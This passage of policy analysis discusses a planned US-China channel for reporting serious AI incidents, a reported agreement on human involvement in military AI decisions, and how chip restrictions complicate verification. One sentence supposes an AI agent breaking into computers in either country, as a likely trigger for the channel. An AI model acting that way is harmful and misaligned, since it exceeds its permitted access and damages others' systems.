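The incident channel still lacked basic rules that autumn. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to be used mainly for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

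Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Less than a week later, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

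After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that the written statements did not include this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

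It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had settled on the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. None of these accounts mentions the number, location or inspection of data centres as a subject of the talks.

The dispute over chips could make an eventual agreement harder to verify. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. If China uses fewer American chips, its rivals can learn less from sales records, and a security device installed only by American manufacturers would be less useful. An agreement that relied on checks inside the chips would have to cover Huawei's as well as Nvidia's, so Chinese engineers would need to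 help design the device from the start.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits. The incident channel could become such a measure for dispersed compute. If ten Chinese data centres lost power on the same night, officials in Beijing could use the channel before concluding that it was sabotage. They could ask whether the Americans knew of a fault in software that both countries used, without saying where the data centres were.
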